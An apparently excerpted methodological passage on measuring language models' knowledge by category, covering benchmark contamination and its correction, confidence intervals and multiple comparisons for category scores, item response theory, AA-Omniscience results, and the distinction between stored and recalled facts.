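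The most direct way to measure the effect of exposure is to train a model on a corpus that includes some test items and leaves out others. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) did this with items from seven benchmarks, including MMLU. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a longer training run. The first four rows of the table come from the earlier study and the last two from the later one.

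| Parameters | Training tokens | Copies of each item | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 7 billion | 4 | 5 |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 4 | 11 |
| 1.6 billion | 7 billion | 4 | 20 |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 144 | 51 |
| 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 144 | 19 |

Larger models gain more from the same exposure, and longer training reduces the gain. Four copies raised accuracy by 20 points in a model trained on about four tokens per parameter, but by one point in a model of similar size trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Many current models are trained on at least that many, so a few stray copies may have little effect on their accuracy.

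The gain shrinks as training continues because the model forgets the test items. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared. Wei and colleagues found with their Hubble models that items inserted only in the first quarter of training had no measurable effect on the finished model, while those inserted only in the last quarter had a stronger effect than items spread throughout. Developers should therefore check the data from the final stages of training most carefully.

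Most of these benchmarks test common sense more than knowledge, but the Hubble experiments also included PopQA's factual questions. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a single copy of a PopQA question raised accuracy on the inserted questions. Inserting items had little effect on the questions left out from the same tests, apart from small gains on PopQA and some on HellaSwag. Test builders can therefore still get a nearly fair score from the items that did not leak.

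The evidence on reworded items is mixed. Training Hubble models on paraphrases of MMLU questions did not help them answer the originals. The 13-billion-parameter model that Roig mentions benefited from reworded copies, possibly because the copies made up much more of its training data. Plain facts seem to carry over between wordings better than exam questions do. When Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrased biographies of invented people into the training data, the models could answer new questions about those people. Paraphrased leaks may therefore be a greater problem for a test like Doge than the MMLU result suggests.

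Developers' estimates for real models vary. According to Bordt and colleagues, OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's reported results, while Meta estimated that Llama 3 might have gained up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag. Such estimates compare results on flagged and clean items, but the two groups can differ in difficulty as well as exposure.

### An audit of MMLU by field

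In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026), Reddy M and Karmakar compared exposure to MMLU between fields. They ran three experiments on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B. For the first and third experiments, they drew nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all.

In the first experiment, they searched the web for the opening 150 characters of each question. They flagged a question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the questions.

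In the second experiment, GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each of 100 other questions from six subjects. One was a paraphrase, and the other, an indirect version, also replaced names with descriptions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

In the third experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar hid part of each question and asked models to restore it. In one task, they hid a wrong option and told the model which option was correct. They counted a response as a success if it shared at least half the words with the hidden option. In the other task, they hid a word in the question. On average, models succeeded at one task or the other for 72.5% of the questions, which the researchers take as evidence that the models had memorised most of them.

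The table shows the results by field for the first experiment and for the hidden options in the third.

| Field | Questions | Found on the web | Hidden option partly restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 171 | 18.1% | 55.9% |
| Professional subjects | 126 | 12.7% | 44.8% |
| Social sciences | 99 | 12.1% | 39.1% |
| Humanities | 117 | 10.3% | 38.0% |

Reddy M and Karmakar say that all three experiments produce this ranking, but the second does not. With indirect wording, accuracy fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, 13.5 in computer science, 8.3 in biology, 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history. The average fall was about 9 points for the three science subjects and 11 for the two humanities subjects, and the experiment included no social sciences. The researchers link the falls in law and ethics to high web exposure, but the figures they cite are for accounting, philosophy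 and moral disputes. None of the subjects they tested is among the 15 with the highest exposure.

The web results by field are also imprecise. The 7.8-point gap between science and the humanities is about as large as chance could produce in samples of this size. Six of the 12 flagged humanities questions came from philosophy, which had only nine questions in total (a published rate of 66.7%). Without philosophy, the humanities rate would be under 6%.

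The study also gives an "estimated performance gain" of between 3.0 and 5.4 points for each field. This is accuracy multiplied by the exposure rate and by 0.4, so it relies on an assumption about the effect of exposure. Measuring the effect would have required comparing the models' scores on flagged and unflagged questions.

The tables for the second experiment are inconsistent. Accuracy on the original questions averages 61.5% across models but 66.0% across subjects, so the drop on the indirect versions is either 7.0 or 11.5 points. The two averages should nearly match because the subjects had almost equal numbers of questions. The indirect versions also require an extra step of reasoning, which could lower accuracy even in a model that had never seen the originals.

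The 72.5% figure from the third experiment is the least convincing. A model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, or a missing option from the other three, especially when the options are numbers. Easily guessed options could explain why science ranks first. DeepSeek-R1 partly restored 76.6% of the hidden options but never restored one exactly or filled in a missing word. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that it had stored the ideas without the wording. A fault in how they read its output seems more likely, and would also explain why it answered only 29% of the ordinary questions correctly, barely better than chance.

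The third experiment lacked a proper comparison group of questions that the models were unlikely to have seen. *INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026), a test of actuarial knowledge, came closer to having one. It asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to reconstruct the answer options for two groups of questions, one with sources that were easy to find online and one without. The models scored between 27 and 38 out of 100 on the first group and between 27 and 32 on the second. Models can therefore often reconstruct part of a question's options even when there is little sign that they have seen it.

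The audit is reasonable evidence that exposure to MMLU varies between subjects, but weak evidence for the exact ranking of fields. Researchers could test the ranking by searching an open corpus for every MMLU question instead of nine per subject.

### How exposure distorts a category profile

When exposure differs between categories, it changes their relative scores as well as the total. Suppose a model would score 50% in both science and the humanities without exposure, but has memorised every question that Reddy M and Karmakar found on the web. It would score 59% in science and 55% in the humanities, a false gap of 4 points. If exposure raised accuracy on those questions by only one point, as four copies did in Bordt and Pawelczyk's long training run, the false gap would be less than a tenth of a point.

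Equal exposure across categories can also distort the profile. If a model would answer 80% of the items in one category and 30% in another correctly without exposure, and it memorises 30% of the items in each, it will score 86% and 51%, which shrinks the gap from 50 points to 35. Memorisation raises the lower score more, so contamination tends to hide the gaps that a diagnostic test is meant to find.

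In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much the effect depends on which items leak. They used the Hubble models to simulate tests of 500 questions in which 30% had leaked. When the leaked items were chosen at random and had at least 64 copies each, scores were typically 13.1 points too high on MMLU and 24.0 points too high on PopQA. The error was larger on PopQA, probably because models write their own answers to it and can seldom guess correctly. On MMLU, the error was only 0.5 points when the leaked items were all easy, since the model could already answer them, but 29.2 points when they were all hard.

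Removing leaked items does not always give an accurate score. If hard items leak more often, the remaining items are easier than the full test, and the score on them is too high. In the simulation with hard MMLU items, giving less weight to items that a membership test flagged as likely leaked reduced the error only from 29.2 to 22.3 points.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the results on suspect items with predictions:

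corrected score = (1/n) Σ [eᵢcᵢ + (1 − eᵢ)yᵢ]

Here eᵢ is the estimated probability that item i leaked, yᵢ is 1 if the model answered it correctly and 0 if not, and cᵢ is the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak. They estimated cᵢ from another model's confidence in the correct answer. This reduced the error with hard MMLU items to 15.4 points and the error with randomly leaked PopQA items from 24.0 to 9.1. A drawback for diagnostic tests is that gaps in the other model's knowledge could affect the corrected category scores.

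To estimate eᵢ, developers need some items they know the model has seen. Wei and colleagues propose "spiking" the corpus by inserting a few test items at known rates. About ten inserted items were enough to calibrate a simple membership test, and Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as test items. Developers would have to insert them before training, and would still struggle to detect items with only one or two copies in the corpus.

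### Scoring clean and flagged items separately

Chen and colleagues scored recent models separately on questions that appeared to be online and on the rest. They searched Google for three 13-word sequences from each of about 500 questions and flagged a question if an official exam page appeared in the top ten results. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on the flagged questions and 91.3% on the rest, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower on the flagged questions than on the rest. All three models also did about as well on questions from May 2026, which they are unlikely to have seen in training, as on older ones. These results suggest that exposure had little effect, but judging by the percentages, only 34 questions were flagged, so one answer changes the score on them by about 3 points. The team had also reworded the questions before searching, so the search may have missed some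 whose originals were online.

Separate scores matter most when categories differ in exposure. In this invented example, two categories of 150 items have the same overall score.

| Category | Clean items | Score on clean items | Flagged items | Score on flagged items | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 100 | 45% | 50 | 90% | 60% |
| Health | 140 | 60% | 10 | 60% | 60% |

By overall score, the model does equally well in both subjects, but on clean items it does 15 points worse in science. Few developers publish enough to reveal such a difference. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that only three reported any test for contamination.

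A developer with access to the corpus could proceed as follows.

1. Search the corpus for each complete item, for its list of wrong answers, and for documents that contain several items from the test. Search by meaning for reworded copies.
2. Read the matches. Flag copies and paraphrases of the item, but not articles that merely state the fact.
3. Treat close variants of a flagged item as flagged too. Bordt and colleagues found that all the common benchmarks they examined contain near-duplicate questions, or questions that give away the answer to another.
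4. Score the clean and flagged items separately in every category, using the same scoring method for both.
5. Allow for differences in difficulty by running an older model, trained before the test was published, on the same two groups. The effect of exposure is then roughly (F − C) − (F₀ − C₀), where F and C are the new model's scores on flagged and clean items, and F₀ and C₀ are the older model's. If the new model scores 80% and 60%, and the older one 45% and 40%, the estimate is 15 points.
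6. Report both scores for every category, with the number of items behind each (a score from ten flagged items is very uncertain), and describe the search that produced the flags.

Testers without access to the training corpus can search the web for the test items instead, and compare the model's results on original and reworded items. They should label flagged items "possibly exposed", because a copy on the web may never have entered the training data.

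## Reporting results by category

The weights of the categories can decide which model has the highest total score. For example, if a test has 900 science items and 100 arts items, and each item counts equally, a model that is slightly better on science can rank above one that is much better on arts.

| Model | Science | Arts | Pooled score | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 40% | 76.0% | 60% |
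| Y | 72% | 68% | 71.6% | 70% |

Model X leads on the pooled score because nine-tenths of the items are about science. Model Y leads on the equal-weight average because it beats X by 28 points in the arts and trails by only 8 in science. X comes first if science has more than about 78% of the weight, and Y does otherwise.

### Uneven subjects in real tests

MMLU's subjects differ greatly in size. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists 1,534 test questions for professional law but only 100 each for abstract algebra, business ethics and several other subjects. Professional law therefore makes up about 11% of a pooled MMLU score, but less than 2% of an average over the 57 subjects.

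In the first published MMLU results, the order of two GPT-3 models depends on how their scores are averaged. Hendrycks and colleagues report weighted averages of 26.0% for the model with 13 billion parameters and 25.9% for the one with 2.7 billion. Averaging the four subject groups equally puts the smaller model ahead, by 26.4% to 25.9%, because its good result in the social sciences then counts for more. Both models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so neither order shows which one knew more.

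Weighting had a clearer effect in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which uses questions from Taiwan's examinations. A Qwen model scored 82.19% on the full set of about 256,000 questions. Reweighting its results to match a sample with at most 150 questions per subject lowered its score to 80.1%, because the largest subjects were medical ones in which it did well. This drop is small compared with the differences between subjects. The model scored 97% to 98% in clinical medicine and 43% to 50% in subjects such as tax law and civil procedure.

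### Margins of error in small categories

A category score is an estimate from a limited number of items. If a model answers a share a of n items correctly, the standard error is

SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

and the usual 95% confidence interval is a ± 1.96 × SE. On Doge, 5★E scored .57 in Geography on 150 items. The standard error is about 4 points, so the interval runs from .49 to .65. If testers repeatedly drew new sets of 150 items in the same way, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's accuracy on all the facts from which they drew.

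The margin of 8 points either way for geography assumes that the questions are a random draw from a much larger pool, an assumption Miller (2024) makes explicit in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Doge's builders picked their facts by hand, so the true uncertainty about geography as a whole could be larger.

The usual interval also becomes unreliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval did better. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely and updates it with the results.

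For a score near 50% on 150 items, the choice of method hardly matters. The Wilson interval for 5★E's Geography score is also .49 to .65. It matters for very high or low scores, which are common when a strong model takes an easy test. For a model with 147 correct answers out of 150, the usual interval is 95.8% to 100.2%, which includes impossible values, while the Wilson interval is 94.3% to 99.3%. For a model that misses all four questions about an occupation, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 49%.

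Related questions add less information than independent ones. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Models tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, and the standard error tripled when he accounted for this. Doge mostly avoids the problem by taking at most one fact from each article. A test with several wordings of each fact should treat all the wordings as one cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions, and cites research that found that reported standard errors are 40% to 60% too small in typical evaluations. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for such calculations.

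If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, testers can also reduce the error by asking each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference between two models that a 198-question test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when every question is asked ten times. Further repetition helps less and less because it doesn't reduce the error that comes from having only 198 questions.

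### Comparing two categories

To test whether a model's accuracy differs between two categories, testers divide the difference by its standard error:

z = (a₁ − a₂)/√(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂)

5★E scored .57 in Geography and .39 in Entertainment & Pop Culture. The difference of .18 has a standard error of .057, so z is about 3.2. If accuracy were equal in both categories, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.15% of the time, well under the usual 5% threshold.

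The gap between Geography and Entertainment is no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Twelve categories form 66 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about three false positives on average even if there were no real differences. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 66 tests, a gap needs a z-score of about 3.4 to be significant, and the one between Geography and Entertainment is below that.

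Testers can keep more statistical power by making fewer comparisons. Comparing each category with the other 11 combined takes only 12 tests and requires a z of about 2.9. Geography exceeds this threshold, with a z of about 3.5, because the other categories' combined average of .42 is based on 1,650 items and is therefore quite precise. Testers should choose the comparisons before looking at the results, since otherwise they can pick whichever method gives a significant result.

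The other 11 scores show no clear differences. They range from .39 to .50, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If 5★E had the same accuracy in all 11 categories, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points. 5★E may still be more accurate in some of these categories than in others, but 150 items per category are too few to tell.

Builders can calculate in advance how many items they need. The number per category is

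n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)]/δ²

where δ is the gap they want to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the probability of detecting a gap that really exists, at 80%. For a 10-point gap between scores near 50%, n is about 390. With a correction for 66 pairs, it rises to nearly 900. A test with 150 items per category would detect a single 10-point gap only about 40% of the time, and needs a gap of about 16 points to reach 80% power.

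### Comparing two models on the same items

Comparing two models within a category takes fewer items, because both answer the same questions. Items that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference between them. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the differences on individual questions, which is equivalent to

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on the same items. In Geography, 5★E leads ConvE by .57 to .46. If their results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 5.7 points and z would be 1.9, just short of significance. If r is .5, the standard error falls to 4.1 points and z rises to 2.7. Kocijan and colleagues published only category scores, so someone would have to rerun the models to find r.

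If two models' item scores correlate at .5 and both models score near 50%, about 200 items are enough to detect a 10-point difference between them with 80% power. That is half the number needed in each category when comparing two categories. Smaller differences still require large tests. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions when the models' token probabilities are used as scores. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual paired interval was also too narrow in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian version.

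Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, show how much results can differ between subjects. They compared 15 models on every MMLU subject, averaging over 100 versions of the prompt, and used paired tests to calculate a range of plausible ranks for each model in each subject. The models formed several distinct groups in high school macroeconomics, but in abstract algebra their ranges overlapped almost completely, and the data did not support ranking any model above another.

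Neuhof and Benjamini used Holm's correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's but gives the same protection against false alarms. It compares the smallest of K p-values with .05/K, the next smallest with .05/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

### Sharing information between categories

A small category's score becomes more stable if the calculation also uses results from the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and its simplest form is a weighted average:

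estimate = (1 − B) × category score + B × average of all categories

B is the share of the variance between category scores that comes from chance. For 5★E, the variance of the 12 scores is about .0029, and chance alone would produce about .0016, so B is a little over one half. The estimate for Geography falls from .57 to .49 and the estimate for Entertainment rises from .39 to .42, which narrows the gap between them from 18 points to about 8.

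According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), partial pooling gives more stable estimates than either combining all the data or keeping every group separate, particularly when groups differ in size. In a diagnostic test, though, it has the serious drawback of pulling unusually low scores towards the average, when those may be the scores the developer is looking for. Geography's lead over the other categories may also be a real exception that the formula treats as mostly luck.

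*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design that shares information among the subdomains of each domain but treats the domains as independent. This would suit Doge better, because results from other sports would help stabilize the estimate for baseball without pulling the estimate for Sports & Recreation towards the one for Science.

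Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, share information across subjects on a much larger scale. They analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. Their method estimates each model's ability in every subject along with a general ability, and draws the two together with a penalty whose strength is determined from the data. In simulations with 50 to 100 questions per subject, the method estimated subject abilities substantially more accurately than analysing each subject separately.

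On most subjects, the models ranked in nearly the same order as they did on general ability. The rank correlation was above .98 for many subjects in history, biology, medicine and law, but only .70 for "global facts" and .44 for college mathematics. A single score for all subjects would have hidden these exceptions.

### Why scores in different fields are not comparable

Category scores are good for comparing models within a category, but not for comparing one field with another, because the items in one category may be easier. For example, even a statistically significant difference between 57% in geography and 39% in entertainment does not show that a model knows more about geography. The geography items may have better-known subjects or less tempting wrong answers.

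MMLU's subjects differ in difficulty. Xie and colleagues found that more than half of the models answered every marketing question correctly, while most high school mathematics questions were answered incorrectly by more than half of them. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) drew 100 questions from each MMLU subject to make the subjects comparable, but equal numbers of questions do not remove differences in difficulty.

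One remedy is to test people on the same items. If educated adults answer 70% of the geography items and 40% of the medical ones correctly, a model that scores 60% on both is below them in geography and well above them in medicine. The comparison depends on who takes the test, since doctors would score far higher than 40% on the medical items. Hendrycks and colleagues report that untrained crowdworkers scored 34.5% on MMLU and estimate that experts would score about 89.8%. They based the expert estimate on the scores of top candidates in real exams, such as 87% on US medical licensing exams, and guessed where they had no data. Neither overall figure shows which subjects are harder. Kocijan and colleagues give no human scores for Doge.

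An easier remedy is to compare the model with a reference model in every category. 5★E's largest advantage over ConvE is 18 points, in Science, and it has none in Lifestyles & Social Issues. Geography, where 5★E scores highest, ranks only fifth by this measure. But both models learned from OLPBENCH, so a gap in that corpus would lower both scores and might not show up in the comparison. To find gaps in a corpus, developers need reference models trained on other text, ideally several.

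Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of every item from the answers of many models. The version that Xie and colleagues use gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(aθ + d))

Here θ is the model's ability in the subject, d is how easy the item is, and a, which now stands for discrimination, is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model gets more credit for correctly answering items that stronger models tend to get right.

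This method corrects for difficulty only relative to the models in the data. Xie and colleagues scale the abilities so that the average model has a θ of zero in every subject. A model with a θ of 1 in both history and law is equally far above the average model in each, on a scale set by how much the models differ. If every model's training text contained too little African history, the method would classify questions on that subject as difficult, and the estimates would not reveal the shared gap. Human baselines can reveal such gaps, so the two remedies complement each other.

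Item response theory can also help find faulty questions. In MMLU, 19.6% of questions had an estimated discrimination of zero. On average, only 17.1% of models answered these correctly, compared with 64.5% for the rest, and better models tended to do slightly worse on them. Such questions were especially common in virology, college chemistry, formal logic and professional law, where human reviewers had also found many faults. A wrong answer key would produce this pattern, because models that give the right answer are marked wrong. Faulty questions can have a large effect on rankings. Gema and colleagues found that the largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th on all the virology questions they reviewed but first on those without errors.

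### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, released in November 2025 by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports frontier models' knowledge by field. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues had a GPT-5 agent write questions from authoritative sources, then revise or remove those that were too easy, ambiguous or dependent on a particular text. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the agent revised it to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020. Most of the sources are in English, and many are from the United States and Britain.

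The main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and was one of only three models above zero. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for Grok 4 and GPT-5, but gave fewer wrong answers than either.

Models from three companies led in at least one domain:

| Domain | Highest Omniscience Index |
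|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) |
| Business | GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) |
| Health | Grok 4 (xAI) |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 (xAI) |

A weaker model could also do relatively well in one field. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people who need specialised knowledge should choose a model by its results in that field. This advice is sound and only requires comparing models within a field, although a model's lead there may partly reflect better judgement about when to decline to answer.

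Some of the leads may also be too small to trust. For a model with Claude 4.1 Opus's mix of right and wrong answers, the score on a domain of 1,000 questions would have a margin of error of about 5 index points. Jackson and colleagues justify running each model only once by noting that scores hardly changed over ten repetitions. Those repetitions show that the models answer consistently, but they don't measure how much the scores would change with a different set of questions.

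Artificial Analysis published 600 of the questions and kept the rest private. Jackson and colleagues warn that this public set is too small for reliable results by domain or topic. With about 100 questions per domain, the margin of error would be around 16 index points, and a typical topic would have only 14 questions.

In October 2026, version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. If some domains lost more easy questions than others, their relative scores will have changed too. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of .991. This supports using the public set to rank models overall, but the warning about domains still applies. The November 2025 domain leaders are also an outdated guide to choosing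 a model, since Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer ones.

### Whether to report a total

Kocijan and colleagues give no total for Doge because a total would give some areas of knowledge more weight than others. It would have been better to report one and explain its weighting, since any reader can average the 12 published scores, which gives .33 for TuckER, .34 for ConvE and .44 for 5★E. Including these averages might also have helped the team notice its mistaken sentence about ConvE.

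A total score is much more precise than a category score. On Doge's 1,800 items, the margin of error is about 2 points for the total and 8 for a category. Developers who compare dozens of training runs need a single number that varies little by chance, and a total can show that a model has improved before any category score can.

Xie and colleagues' results also support using a total to rank models. Models' scores on a typical pair of MMLU subjects had a correlation of about .92. A plain average over subjects ranked the models in nearly the same order as the more elaborate method, with a rank correlation of .96 and 19 of the same top 20 models. These figures probably overstate how consistently models perform across subjects. About 98% of the 4,272 models were community-made variants of a few base models, and they ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters. When models differ that much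 in size, the larger ones tend to score higher in every subject. Models of similar strength could differ more from subject to subject, as the leaders on AA-Omniscience do.

A model can also know some subjects much better than others even when scores across subjects are highly correlated. If every model scores 40 points lower in law than in medicine, the models will rank in the same order in both subjects, and the correlation will be perfect. A developer who relied on the total score would miss the weakness in law.

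Results from a diagnostic test should include both the category scores and a total. The category scores should come first, since they are the purpose of the test, and the total should be reported with its weights. An equal-weight average is the best default when the categories are meant to matter equally. If the categories differ much in size, the report should also include the pooled score, calculated over all questions together, because a large gap between the two totals shows that the choice of weights affects the result.

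### A model results table

The following table uses invented results for a test with short written answers. Each of the four categories began with 400 items, but the developer removed 50 science items after finding copies of them in the training corpus. The reference model is older and was trained on different text. Brackets contain 95% intervals. The intervals for the differences assume a correlation of .5 between the two models' results. After Holm's correction for four tests, the new model's gains in history, science and the arts are significant, but its result in health is not distinguishable from the reference model's. The two totals agree because the categories are nearly equal in size.

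| Category | Items | New model | Reference model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 400 | 72% (67 to 76) | 65% | +7 (2 to 12) |
| Science | 350 | 66% (61 to 71) | 60% | +6 (1 to 11) |
| Arts | 400 | 63% (58 to 68) | 50% | +13 (8 to 18) |
| Health | 400 | 51% (46 to 56) | 53% | −2 (−7 to 3) |
| Equal-weight average | 1,550 | 63% (61 to 65) | 57% | +6 (4 to 8) |
| Pooled score | 1,550 | 63% (60 to 65) | 57% | +6 (4 to 8) |

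## What a low score in a category means

Kocijan and colleagues built Doge partly to show developers which subjects need more training data. This use assumes that a model scores badly in a subject because its training corpus contains too little about that subject. Chance and unusually hard items can also lower a score, but even a real weakness can have other causes. The model may fail to retrieve facts stored in its weights, or it may get a fact right in one wording and wrong in another. Later training may have made it decline questions on the subject. It may also be too small to retain everything in its training data. In these cases, adding more text on the subject is often the wrong remedy.

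### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues designed WikiProfile to distinguish between facts that a model's weights lack and facts that the model holds but cannot produce. Each of its 2,150 facts comes with the preceding Wikipedia passage, usually about 100 words long. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson.

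A model that has stored the fact should reproduce it most easily in this setting, which resembles its training. In one task, the model continues the passage, and in the other, it answers a question that replaces the unfinished last sentence. It gives eight answers to each task without writing out any reasoning first. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are correct.

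For the fact to count as known, the model must answer four questions about it correctly without seeing the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band. In each pair, one question is worded much like Wikipedia and the other uses everyday language. The model answers the questions both with and without thinking, and the results determine which of five groups each fact belongs to.

| Profile | Encoded? | Passes all four questions? | What it suggests |
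|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | The fact is easy to reach |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | The fact is stored but hard to reach |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | Later training might improve access |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | The model may have worked it out or guessed |
| Encoding failure | No | No | The corpus or the model may be too small |

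GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's remaining errors. A developer who treated all these errors as gaps in the corpus would mostly be looking for text that the model had already learned from.

Smaller models had stored far fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. All the facts come from Wikipedia, which Google very probably included in the training data for every size. Most of the smallest model's failures are therefore more likely due to its limited capacity or shorter training than to facts missing from the training data.

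Model size can also affect some subjects more than others. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, reports that the gains from larger models differed substantially between topics. Accuracy on questions about religion rose by about 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Two models of different sizes trained on the same corpus could therefore have different weakest categories.

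Recall failures were most common for rare facts and reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions for 74%. A category with many obscure subjects or reversed questions can therefore score low even if the model has stored nearly all the facts in that category.

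In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled. It recovered at most about 20% of facts that were not encoded. The gains were largest where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

Thinking helps even though the facts require no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that it mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Thinking could also make the answers more varied, giving a model more chances to hit the right one, but that would not explain why the reasoning models became more consistent across their eight answers. By contrast, prompting the Gemma models to reason step by step made at least one correct answer more likely but consistently correct answers less likely. Thinking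 is therefore a better test of stored knowledge in models trained to use it.

Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how they are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 95% chance of success on each task and question, it would appear to encode 99.75% of the facts but know only 81%. Results on the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is probably smaller. The definitions affect the comparison of rare and popular facts less, because they are the same for both groups.

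WikiProfile also covers only facts that appear in Wikipedia, so the high encoding rates may not hold for facts about local government or consumer products. A low score in those categories may well mean that the facts were missing from the training text.

### Sensitivity to wording

Doge's paired items show how much a small change of wording can matter. Kocijan and colleagues replaced an entity or a relation with a synonym from the Oxford English Dictionary, or reversed the relation. The reversed version of the Mandela item is (?, has the first black president, Nelson Mandela), with the same answer, South Africa, and the same nine other options.

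A consistent model would rank the correct answer the same in both versions. The table shows the standard deviation of the change in the correct answer's rank among ten options.

| Change | Pairs | TuckER | ConvE | 5★E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for an entity | 129 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Synonym for a relation | 735 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Reversed relation | 863 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

If a model ranked the options at random both times, the change in the correct answer's rank would have a standard deviation of √(2 × (10² − 1)/12), or about 4.1. TuckER's result for entity synonyms is close to that. All three models had some knowledge of the facts, but replacing a name with a synonym could move the correct answer almost anywhere in the list.

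5★E was the most consistent when the relation changed. Kocijan and colleagues suggest that this may be related to its better scores on Doge, particularly in Science and World History, which contain 19% of the relation synonyms. An even spread would put about 17% of the pairs in any two of the 12 categories, so these two subjects cannot explain much. 5★E's higher overall accuracy is a more plausible reason, because when a model ranks the right answer near the top in both versions, the answer's rank can differ only slightly between them.

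The average change was small because many of the individual changes cancelled out. A category's mean rank may therefore stay much the same after rewording, even though the model now misses different items. A list of missed items is a poor guide to choosing new documents, because the model may have learned some of those facts in a different wording.

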